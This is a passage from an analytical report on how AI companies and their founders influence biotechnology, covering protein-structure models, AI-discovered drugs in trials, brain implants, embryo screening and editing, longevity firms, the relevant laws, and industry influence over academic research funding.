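The hyperscalers also host biomedical data. Researchers analyse UK Biobank's data on a platform that runs on Amazon's cloud, and the All of Us platform runs on Google's. Hosting doesn't entitle Amazon or Google to use the data for their own purposes. But UK Biobank's data fills tens of petabytes, so moving it would be slow and expensive, which gives Amazon some bargaining power over prices. The hyperscalers have a stronger form of this power over the AI developers that rent their infrastructure.

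The most valuable data for drug design may be in drugmakers' archives, including records of failed molecules that never appeared in a journal. An employee of XtalPi, a Chinese AI drug company, told 刘 that large AI developers lack both this kind of data and the laboratories to synthesise and test what their models propose. XtalPi has an interest in making this claim because it sells laboratory services, but the Merck agreement fits it. In *Big Tech's AI ambitions could be a boon for biotech startups*, Davis (2026) quotes an investor, Luca Giani, whose view also fits the claim. He expects AI companies' demand for proprietary biological data to bring biotechs new revenue and financing.

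### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

If AI companies have an enduring advantage anywhere in biology, it should be in predictive models. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic published in *Nature* in May 2024, is a good test of this. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind had released its code. AlphaFold 3 also predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs, but DeepMind withheld its code.

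Outside researchers could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website. At launch, the site allowed ten predictions a day, barred commercial use and supported only a short list of small molecules, so a chemist couldn't test a new drug candidate on it. Isomorphic had the full version. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had published results that nobody could check. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and gave academics access to the trained parameters on request, but it still banned commercial use and training competing models on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

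By then competitors had reproduced much of it from the published description. One common test, PoseBusters, measures how often a model places a small molecule within two ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of its true position on a protein.

| Model | First release | Commercial use | Accuracy reported by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Not allowed | 76% on PoseBusters |
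| Chai-1 | September 2024 | Restricted at first, then free (Apache 2.0) | 77% on PoseBusters |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | Free (MIT licence) | Close to AlphaFold 3 overall |
| Boltz-2 | June 2025 | Free (MIT licence) | Also predicts binding strength, approaching slow physics simulations |
| OpenFold3 preview | October 2025 | Free (Apache 2.0) | Behind AlphaFold 3 for some types of molecule |

DeepMind's exclusive lead therefore lasted four to six months, about as long as open-weight language models lag behind closed ones. The followers benefited because the paper explained the method in detail and the main training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling for half a century.

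Škrinjar and colleagues showed in 2025 that AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model from ByteDance all became much less accurate when the protein and drug were unlike anything in their training data. New drugs often are, so a model could match AlphaFold 3's scores and still be inaccurate for the drugs chemists are trying to develop.

In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that its newer system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a benchmark of unfamiliar molecules. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide what is worth making. This time Isomorphic published results without the code or a full account of the method, so imitators have much less to copy. Its agreements with drugmakers may also give it data that imitators can't get. The AlphaFold 3 episode is therefore a poor guide to how long this lead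 will last. Google has broken up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to Isomorphic or Gemini.

Open-model projects have also advanced. The company behind Boltz raised $110 million in November 2026 and says it works with six of the twenty largest drugmakers, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. BioWorld reported in October 2025 that drugmakers had begun to pool structural data for AI. In one project, companies including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson train a version of OpenFold3 on their confidential structures without showing them to one another. If this works, drugmakers could get some of the benefit of private data without handing it to an AI company.

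Anthropic itself relies on open models. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude used open-source design tools to make proteins that attach to chosen targets, and succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic later had Claude speed up more than 30 open-source biology models about fourfold on average, and released the code. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) puts the budget for the protein experiment at up to $10,000 per target, or about 2,500 hours on one H100. Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have done that much computing in about eight seconds. A small biotech can therefore afford the compute without owning chips, and the hyperscalers' huge fleets give them little advantage in designing an individual protein.

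### Do better models produce better drugs?

Clinical trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in small groups, phase 2 gives the first serious evidence of whether the drug works, and phase 3 checks this in many more patients. As of September 2026, no AI-designed drug had received approval, according to *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?* (Pearlman, 2026).

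The most widely quoted success rates for AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. Of 24 molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, which is well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. With only ten trials, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Individual trials have had mixed results. Insilico Medicine tested rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, in 71 patients. After twelve weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fallen by 20 millilitres in the placebo group, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. Recursion dropped its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain in 2025 after an early sign of benefit faded. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring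 in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, failed in an early trial. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib succeeded in phase 3 in late 2025, but its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.

The high success rate in phase 1 is worth less than it seems. Between 2011 and 2020, by the averages of the American trade group BIO, 52% of drugs passed phase 1, 29% of the remainder passed phase 2, 58% passed phase 3 and regulators approved 91% of those. The chance that a drug entering trials would reach patients was therefore

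0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8%

Raising the first figure to 87.5%, the rate in Jayatunga's sample, lifts the total to about 13%. But developers would still need to start about 6.5 phase 2 programmes for every approval, and trials get expensive in the later phases. To reduce the number of phase 2 programmes needed, AI would have to predict which drugs work in people.

Pearlman doubts it can do so soon, because scientists understand too little of how the body responds to a drug. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72%, as its designers intended, but patients taking it died at a 58% higher rate than those on placebo. The molecule had also activated a hormonal pathway that nobody had considered. A model that designed a better-fitting molecule for the same target would not have prevented this.

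Clinical trials also limit how much AI can speed up drug development. If discovery and laboratory work take four of the twelve years that a drug needs, eight years would remain even if AI did all of that work overnight. According to Dataconomy, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, accepts that AI can't shorten clinical trials and sees the main gains in data analysis and regulatory paperwork. Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, is more optimistic. He thinks new models could cut development to seven or eight years and, by predicting safety better, double the overall success rate from 8% to 16%. The higher success rate would matter more to costs, because companies would have to put half as many drugs into trials for each approval.

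A fair reply to the sceptics is that drugs finishing phase 2 today came from software that is several years old, so their results are weak evidence about models released in 2026. The largest claims about AI and medicine aren't yet justified, but they could still prove correct.

### How far control carries over

Controlling AI currently gives companies only limited control over biotechnology. AI companies have real influence over the design of molecules and a growing role in the related planning and paperwork. They have little control over sequencing machines, biobanks, trials or factories. A drugmaker that lost access to Claude would lose time, but it could switch to a competing model and would keep its data, patents and patients. Isomorphic would find Merck's data harder to replace.

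A chemist choosing among ten thousand molecules can rank them with Boltz-2 on a rented machine without anyone's permission, and could go on designing if Anthropic changed its terms. But finding a laboratory slot and paying for a trial would be just as hard as before.

Two developments could change this balance. The first is a model that reliably predicts how a drug will act in people, especially if its owner trained it on data that nobody else can obtain. Such a model would ease the bottleneck that now protects drugmakers. The second is an acquisition. Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a frontier lab to buy an entire drug company in 2027. A large enough purchase would give the lab an archive of experiments, a trial organisation and factories, even if it had not shown that its models design better drugs.

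## Who controls human enhancement technology, and what rules apply to it?

Anthropic and OpenAI have bought biotechnology firms directly, but AI's links to human enhancement are mostly through individuals who start a second company or invest their own money. They have funded brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), embryo selection and editing, and anti-ageing medicines. So far the products mostly treat or prevent disease, although some founders want to go much further.

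### Brain implants

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and the coin-sized implant sends the signals to a computer. Software learns which patterns match which intended movements, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by intending to move it.

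In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial of its brain implant, the kind of trial whose results can support an application for approval. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies by then. The new trial is for people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The implant is still experimental, and Neuralink has not said how many people will take part in the trial (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

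Neuralink's competitors make different trade-offs between signal quality and surgical risk. Electrodes inside the brain can read single neurons, but they displace tissue, and scarring can weaken the signal over time. Precision Neuroscience instead lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface. Dina (2026) reports in *'The brain can recover': Ackman backs Precision Neuroscience* that experts think this approach carries less risk of infection or scarring but may be less accurate. Science Corporation's PRIMA, a chip for people with a common form of age-related blindness, restores some ability to read letters and words.

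PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists 31 companies that had raised a combined $4.32 billion by November 2026. These are the five largest by recorded financing.

| Company | Approach | Stage in late 2026 | Financing | Share of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Threads in the cortex | Pivotal trial about to start | $1.24 billion | 29% |
| Science Corporation | Chip in the retina | On sale in Germany | $703 million | 16% |
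| Precision Neuroscience | Film on the brain's surface | US clearance for up to 30 days' use | $405 million | 9% |
| Synchron | Electrodes in a blood vessel | Planning a pivotal trial | $325 million | 8% |
| Merge Labs | Ultrasound and engineered proteins | Early research | $252 million | 6% |

The top five companies have 68% of the money. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is about 1,340, of which Neuralink contributes 830. That would be moderate concentration, about the same as for ownership of AI compute.

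The index tracks financing, which reflects investors' hopes rather than market share, because most of these companies have little or nothing to sell yet. A count of devices in use would look very different, since established manufacturers such as Medtronic have been selling brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease for decades. The index is also incomplete, because PL Neuro chose which companies to include and left out funding rounds it couldn't reconcile, including about $210 million for the Chinese company StairMed. Even so, five of the ten best-funded companies are Chinese, and Chinese companies account for at least 19% of the total.

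Funding has become much less concentrated since Neuralink's latest round, in June 2025. Just after that round, Neuralink had at least 56% of all the money the 31 companies had raised, which implies an HHI above 3,100. The other companies have since raised more than $2 billion, while the index records no new funding for Neuralink. The index omits companies that failed earlier, so the old figure may be somewhat too high, but a fall this large is unlikely to be an artefact. Alexander, in *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders*, estimated total investment at about $2 billion over the two years to June 2026, nearly the same sum as the index gives.

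Patents could give Neuralink influence over its rivals. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body are laid on the cortex and grow into it. Two of the twelve inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, left Neuralink to found Science Corporation, which is developing its own interface that joins engineered neurons to the brain. Whether Neuralink could use the patent against Science depends on the patent's exact claims.

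### Musk, Altman and their companies

Musk is also chief executive of SpaceX, according to the company's stock-market listing filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). The founder of the best-funded BCI company therefore also runs a frontier AI lab, the former xAI. Neuralink is private and doesn't publish the size of Musk's stake.

Musk's companies do a lot of business with one another. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2025 xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, and SpaceX bought another $144 million. In its filing, SpaceX mentions Musk's involvement in Neuralink and gives up its claim to certain business opportunities. Musk could then presumably take an idea to Neuralink instead of SpaceX, or the reverse, without SpaceX's shareholders being able to object.

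Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a similar double role. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that the company was joining Merge's first funding round and would work with it on AI models for science. It doesn't give the size of OpenAI's stake. The statement lists Altman among Merge's co-founders "in a personal capacity", and Business Today (2026) reports that he also sits on Merge's board.

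In May 2026 the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman asking for OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest. The letter cites press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million. The letter doesn't mention Merge, but Merge would raise the same concern that an executive can use one company's money to raise the value of another.

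Merge is a long way from having a product. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes its plan to read brain activity with ultrasound. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, enough to cover almost all of it, whereas electrodes reach a few millimetres. Ultrasound alone gives only a faint picture of what neurons are doing, so Merge wants to add proteins that make their activity easier to detect. Getting the proteins into the neurons would probably take gene therapy. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a large enough dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

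Merge plans to begin with patients, as its rivals did, but its long-term aim is a device for as many people as possible. Sumner Norman, one of its founders, told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum". If he is right, approval for a medical use is also a step towards an enhancement business.

Devices that need no surgery may bring brain-computer interfaces to healthy people sooner than implants do. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes moving to Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain signals recorded from outside the head into text. Bashkansky predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to AI systems by thinking. This forecast comes from a new employee of the company developing the product, and the skull badly blurs the signals it relies on.

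### Choosing and editing embryos

A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often has several embryos and must choose which to transfer. A clinic can remove a few cells from each, and a laboratory can read their DNA. If the parents carry a gene for a serious disease, the test shows which embryos have inherited it. Height, intelligence and the risk of heart disease are influenced by thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, which companies add up into a polygenic score. Nucleus Genomics charges $9,999 for its screening service, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times.

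The likely benefit of choosing the embryo with the highest score is fairly easy to estimate:

expected gain ≈ σ × √(R²/2) × k

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, 15 points for IQ, and R² is the fraction of the differences between people that the score explains. The formula halves R² because siblings differ from one another less than strangers do. The last term, k, is how far the best of several embryos lies above their average, about 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. If a score explained 10% of the differences in IQ, which is an assumption, choosing among five embryos would add

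15 × √0.05 × 1.16 ≈ 4 points

over choosing at random. That would move an average child to about the 60th percentile. Ten embryos would give about five points. Real gains would probably be smaller, since many couples have fewer viable embryos, the best-scoring one may not implant, and the scores work less well for people whose ancestry is rare in the underlying data.

Screening isn't clearly either treatment or enhancement, because even when parents use it to avoid a disease, it changes which child they have rather than curing anyone.

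Editing goes further, because it can introduce a variant that neither parent has. Researchers change the DNA of an egg, a sperm cell or an embryo, and any resulting child would pass the change on. The usual tools can delete or rearrange DNA near the target, and some cells in an embryo may miss the edit, so testing a few cells can't prove the rest are safe. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for three years.

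The American companies working on embryo gene editing are small and unstable. Bootstrap Bio closed because it ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders quarrelled. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which is testing its technology for repairing disease-causing genes in cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

The best-known survivor is Preventive. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, set it up as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and raised almost $30 million, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. That is less than 1% of the financing in the BCI index. The investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Fortune (2025) also names Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin, as an investor, while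 a Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that the money came from Altman's family office. The reporter also said that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of a couple willing to take part. Harrington denies this and says the company will not try to produce a baby until laboratory research supports it.

### Medicines against ageing

Much of the money in longevity research is going into partial reprogramming. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto showed that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Partial reprogramming switches such genes on only briefly, in the hope that an old skin or nerve cell will regain some youthful functions without changing type. If the genes stay on too long, the cell can lose its identity and form a tumour.

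Human testing has barely begun. In January 2026 the FDA allowed Life Biosciences to try a version that uses three of the four genes in people with damaged optic nerves. The eye is small and fairly isolated, which limits the harm if something goes wrong. Regulators have not yet approved any drug for slowing human ageing. They normally approve drugs for particular diseases, so longevity companies start with a disease whatever their eventual aim. A drug that restored an optic nerve would be an ordinary treatment, even if the same method later turned out to rejuvenate healthy people.

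Several of the owners are familiar from the AI industry:

- Google founded Calico, a longevity company, in 2013, and it now belongs to Alphabet.
- Altos Labs launched in 2022 with $3 billion from investors who included Yuri Milner and, reportedly, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.
- Armstrong co-founded NewLimit, which also works on reprogramming.
- Altman financed the start of Retro Biosciences. A document from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI valued Altman's holding at $258 million at the end of 2025, according to Analytics Drift.

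OpenAI has also worked with Retro. In 2025 the two companies reported that an OpenAI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins, and that cells in a dish then showed more than 50 times the usual level of certain stem-cell markers. The result is impressive as protein design, but it is far from evidence that anyone would live longer.

### Shared investors and shared control

Many of the links between these investors and companies are small shareholdings, though a diagram of them could look like a single group in charge of everything. The investor Bill Ackman's firm and research institute put $42.5 million into Precision at a valuation of just over $1 billion, which would buy about 4% of the company. The institute has also invested in Science Corporation (Dina, 2026, *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m*). The fund manager ARK holds shares in both Precision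 and Neuralink. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, has backed SpaceX, Neuralink and Nucleus.

A shareholder with a 4% stake can't tell a company what to build. Control normally requires a majority of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or a contract the company can't do without. Some economists argue that companies with the same shareholders compete less fiercely, though others dispute the evidence.

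By that test, Alphabet controls Calico. Musk clearly has a say in SpaceX and Neuralink. Altman's position is weaker but broader. He runs OpenAI, sits on Merge's board, holds a large stake in Retro and is linked to Preventive through his family's money. He therefore has interests in AI and in all three kinds of enhancement, but no public evidence shows that he controls Merge, Retro or Preventive.

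Other ties involve no ownership. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of people merging with machines, became an adviser to the BCI startup Subsense, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). Some competitors are former colleagues. Hodak was Neuralink's president before he founded Science, and Benjamin Rapoport co-founded both Neuralink and Precision. Musk and Altman are open enemies. The evidence therefore fits a small social world with overlapping investments better than a single controlling group.

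### Would an early advantage last?

Even without a controlling group, enhancement could make societies more unequal. Nucleus's fee comes on top of the cost of IVF, which in the United States is usually well over $10,000 per attempt. Lee Silver's *Remaking Eden* (1997) imagines rich parents buying an advantage for their children, who grow up to earn more and can buy a better version for their own children. With gene editing, these grandchildren would also inherit the first advantage biologically. After enough generations, schools and hard work could no longer close the gap, and the enhanced families might have enough political power to preserve it.

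In *Better Than Human*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2011) argues that useful technologies tend to spread. Mobile phones were once luxuries for the rich, but within a few decades most of the world's poor had them. He also argues that many enhancements would benefit people other than the user. Someone with a better memory is more productive, and someone with a stronger immune system is less likely to infect others, so governments would have good reasons to subsidise such improvements, as they do schooling and vaccination.

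Buchanan doesn't expect this to happen by itself. With Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, he proposed an international institute to speed up the spread of important inventions. It could award prizes, arrange longer patents for companies that supply poor people cheaply, and as a last resort license an invention to other manufacturers when its owner keeps it scarce.

Buchanan's comparison with phones works better for pills and software than for surgery or embryo editing. People who wait ten years to buy a phone get a better one, but people born before embryo editing became affordable can never have it. A neurosurgeon's time also doesn't get cheaper the way chips do. Some advantages are also worthless once everyone has them. For example, making every child five centimetres taller would give none of them an advantage over the others.

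Current estimates support Buchanan's view. A gain of four IQ points, which is the estimate under generous assumptions, would add little to the advantages rich parents already give their children. Silver's scenario would require much larger effects, repeated over generations, and a technology that stays expensive throughout.

Wide access brings a different problem, because an implant becomes harder to refuse as more colleagues have one. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports an expectation in Silicon Valley that people will be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains to keep up with AI. Nearly equal access could also leave control extremely concentrated, as it would if a billion people relied on one company's device. Apart from compulsory licensing, Buchanan's remedies address unequal access much better than concentrated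 control.

### What the rules cover

American law is stricter about implants than about embryo scores. To get FDA approval for a high-risk device, a company must show that the device is safe and effective for a stated use, but there are easier routes. Precision's film got its 30-day clearance because it was similar enough to electrodes already on the market. Science is seeking an exemption for devices that treat conditions affecting no more than 8,000 Americans a year, which requires evidence of probable benefit instead of full proof that the device works. Science persuaded the FDA that advanced macular degeneration in both eyes is rare enough to qualify.

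An implant sold purely for enhancement would still need approval, because American law also counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or functions of the body. But doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes it wasn't approved for. The FDA also doesn't review low-risk products marketed only for general wellness, so a headset may reach healthy customers without any review, depending on what its maker claims.

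The FDA checks almost nothing about embryo scores, so a company can sell these predictions without first proving to the agency that they are accurate. The FDA tried to extend its authority over tests that laboratories design and run themselves, but a federal court struck down the rule in 2025. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, but some patients have asked for the raw data and sent it to American companies.

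Laws on neural data govern what a company may do with recordings from the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado requires consent but covers only data that companies use, or intend to use, to identify someone. California has no such condition, but its law mainly requires companies to limit their use of the data when a person asks them to.

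UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using the technology on children for non-medical purposes or to monitor workers. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on which parts of it governments turn into law.

The limits on heritable editing are the strictest of these rules. Fortune counts 70 countries that outlaw it or block it by restricting funding. The Independent describes editing to create a baby as illegal in Britain and the United States, but the American ban works indirectly. Congress forbids the FDA to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, as Particle News explains, and no such trial can legally begin without the agency's permission. The ban is a clause in the FDA's annual budget, so it lapses if Congress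 doesn't renew it. It also doesn't stop privately funded laboratory work. Federal money can't pay for research that destroys embryos, which gives private investors unusual influence over what American scientists in this field study. Companies can also look abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

Few of these rules address ownership. If a larger company buys an implant maker, the FDA's approval can pass to the buyer without a new review of the device, and the approval doesn't require the buyer to keep supporting existing patients. Under California's privacy law, handing over customers' data as part of a merger doesn't count as selling it. General competition law can block a purchase, but it has no special rules for implants or embryos.

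The clearest exception is a 1998 European Union directive that bars patents on processes for modifying the human germ line, the DNA that people pass on to their children. A company could still keep its methods secret, and the same investors could still own every clinic that used them.

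## How do companies and their founders shape what scientists study?

University scientists usually choose their own questions, but they need money, equipment, data and legal permission to pursue them. In AI and parts of biology, companies and their founders now supply some of each. Their influence is hard to measure, partly because "ties to industry" covers very different arrangements.

### Four kinds of tie

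Ownership gives the most direct control. A company can move a line of research into a separate business, or spin-out, and keep shares in it, as Alphabet did with Isomorphic Labs. Isomorphic's management chooses its projects, sometimes with a partner drugmaker, and its scientists can't continue a project that management has dropped.

A founder can also set up a non-profit institute. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, and his wife, the paediatrician Priscilla Chan, started the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015. They have since made its laboratories, called Biohub, their main philanthropic project. The couple chose the aim, to model how cells work and eventually cure or prevent all disease, and Biohub's scientists choose experiments that serve it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, reports that Meta, Google DeepMind, the US and Biohub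 are pooling $1.8bn to produce open biological data for AI. Zuckerberg has influence over two of these four funders, Meta and Biohub. Constantin quotes Biohub's Alex Rives, "We have to have some incentive for commercial players", so the companies will presumably get something that outsiders don't.

Grants leave scientists more freedom. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave $40 million to a cancer centre at the University of North Carolina. According to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026), the money will pay for data that could make personalised cancer vaccines more effective. The university could have refused, and its researchers know far more about vaccines than the Foundation does, but the Foundation decided to spend the money on data.

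Companies also give universities computing credits or cheap access to models. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, cites such programmes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud. Marciniak argues that this support may steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform and make their results harder to reproduce. This is plausible, but Marciniak does not measure either effect. The concern is greatest for researchers who test AI models for flaws, because they may need free access from the company whose product they are testing.

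A university that already has an invention can give a company an exclusive licence, which is the sole right to use the invention for some purpose. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, gave Editas Medicine such a licence to treat people with the Broad's version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The Broad's scientists could still study whatever they liked, but Editas gained a large say in which of their discoveries could become treatments.

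### Who does AI research?

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

The latest figures, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), vary enormously with what one counts.

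| Measure | Year | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 92% | 1% |
| First jobs of new AI PhDs (US and Canada) | 2024 | 65% | 33% |
| AI publications | 2024 | 11% | 68% |

The first row covers 95 models. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and companies and universities made five together. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations. A university group that invents a better training method but never trains a large model with it isn't counted, so the row mostly shows who can afford to build leading systems.

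Industry's share of new PhDs peaked at 77% in 2022, and the jobs data no longer support the usual account of a brain drain from universities to companies. From 2022 to 2024, the number of new PhDs going to companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number going to universities rose from 79 to 145, according to Stanford HAI. These counts don't show whether more graduates preferred universities or companies stopped expanding their hiring, and they leave out professors who move to industry later.

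Citations are harder to interpret. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. Google alone was named on seven of the 2024 papers, so the sector count must have put at least one of its collaborations in another category. Companies have also become more secretive, and 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came without their training code. A company that stops publishing loses citations but not necessarily influence, since academics may still devote their research to working out what it did.

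These counts of jobs and output don't show whether academics follow the companies' interests. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as others. Companies might be influencing what other researchers study, but they might also be hiring people whose work was already popular, or paying for bigger experiments.

*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger and colleagues, found that companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and compute. It also found that the variety of topics across the whole field had stopped growing. Companies may be pulling the field towards their own methods, but the findings also fit a simpler explanation, that researchers took up deep learning because it worked.

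### The compute gap

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the processors used for AI, at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey had only about 50 respondents, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the gap between academia and industry is too large for that to matter much. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using computing capacity equivalent to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Even if it had 5,000 employees, that would be about 240 GPUs per employee, though much of the capacity serves customers. Large training runs also need engineers who can split a model across many chips and handle hardware failures, and few university groups employ any.

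A researcher with four GPUs cannot answer some questions, such as whether a safety method still works on a model a hundred times larger. Academics who want to publish therefore have a reason to choose questions that need little compute, even if no company asks them to.

Whether more compute leads to better science is less clear. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao et al., 2025) compared institutions' computing resources with their papers and citations. The number of GPUs had no consistent relation to the number of papers and only a modest one to citations. Total computing speed was more closely related to both, and its relation to the number of papers was clearest for companies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using the GPU resources reported in papers at leading conferences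 on language processing.

The two results are compatible, because an advantage on average is not a guarantee. Both are only correlations. Compute could accompany success without causing it, because a famous laboratory attracts citations, grants and good students, and the grants buy GPUs. To isolate the effect of compute, someone would have to allocate it by lottery and see what the winners went on to study. Public computing programmes with more applicants than capacity would be well placed to try this.

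### Private money in biomedicine

Heidi Ledford reported in *Nature* in October 2026 that non-profit organisations supplied roughly $25 billion, or 11%, of American research funding in 2024. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* gives a similar sum, $27.0 billion, but puts it at 21%, mainly because it uses a smaller total. It counts only basic and applied research at universities and non-profit institutes, about $129 billion, while Ledford's figures imply a total of about $227 billion. All American research and development, most of which companies do for themselves, came to an estimated $993 billion, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, so the Alliance's sum is less than 3% of it.

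The Alliance's 21% is the most useful figure for a university scientist looking for a grant, but it overstates the role of living donors because much of the money comes from endowments, some created by people who died long ago. Conn (2025) puts current giving by non-profit funders to universities at only $7.3 billion a year, compared with $43.8 billion from the federal government.

Technology fortunes are still a small part of this, though they are growing. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, with no timetable, for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, which means preparing society for the risks of AI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, including on jobs and community programmes. Spread evenly over ten years, the $25 billion would come to $2.5 billion a year, about 4% of what the federal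 government spends on research at universities and non-profit institutes.

Funding that makes up a small share of a country's research spending can still be a large share of a small field. Altos Labs' initial $3 billion is several times the few hundred million dollars spent each year by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) division that funds the basic biology of ageing. Altos is a company rather than a charity, but its jobs can still attract young biologists who want to work on reprogramming.

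Money changes what scientists study, but apparently it takes a substantial amount to move a scientist even slightly from their existing subject. Kyle Myers found this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), which examined how scientists responded when the NIH offered grants for particular topics. A new funder therefore probably has more effect on people who have not yet settled on a subject than on established professors.

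That resistance may weaken when other money is scarce. At a forum held by the Universities Research Association (URA), a consortium of research universities, participants said that competition for federal grants is pushing academics towards private funders. Universities also want more training in dealing with those funders and their priorities, according to URA's *Research Policy Forum on Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026). These are impressions, but they come from administrators who see the applications.

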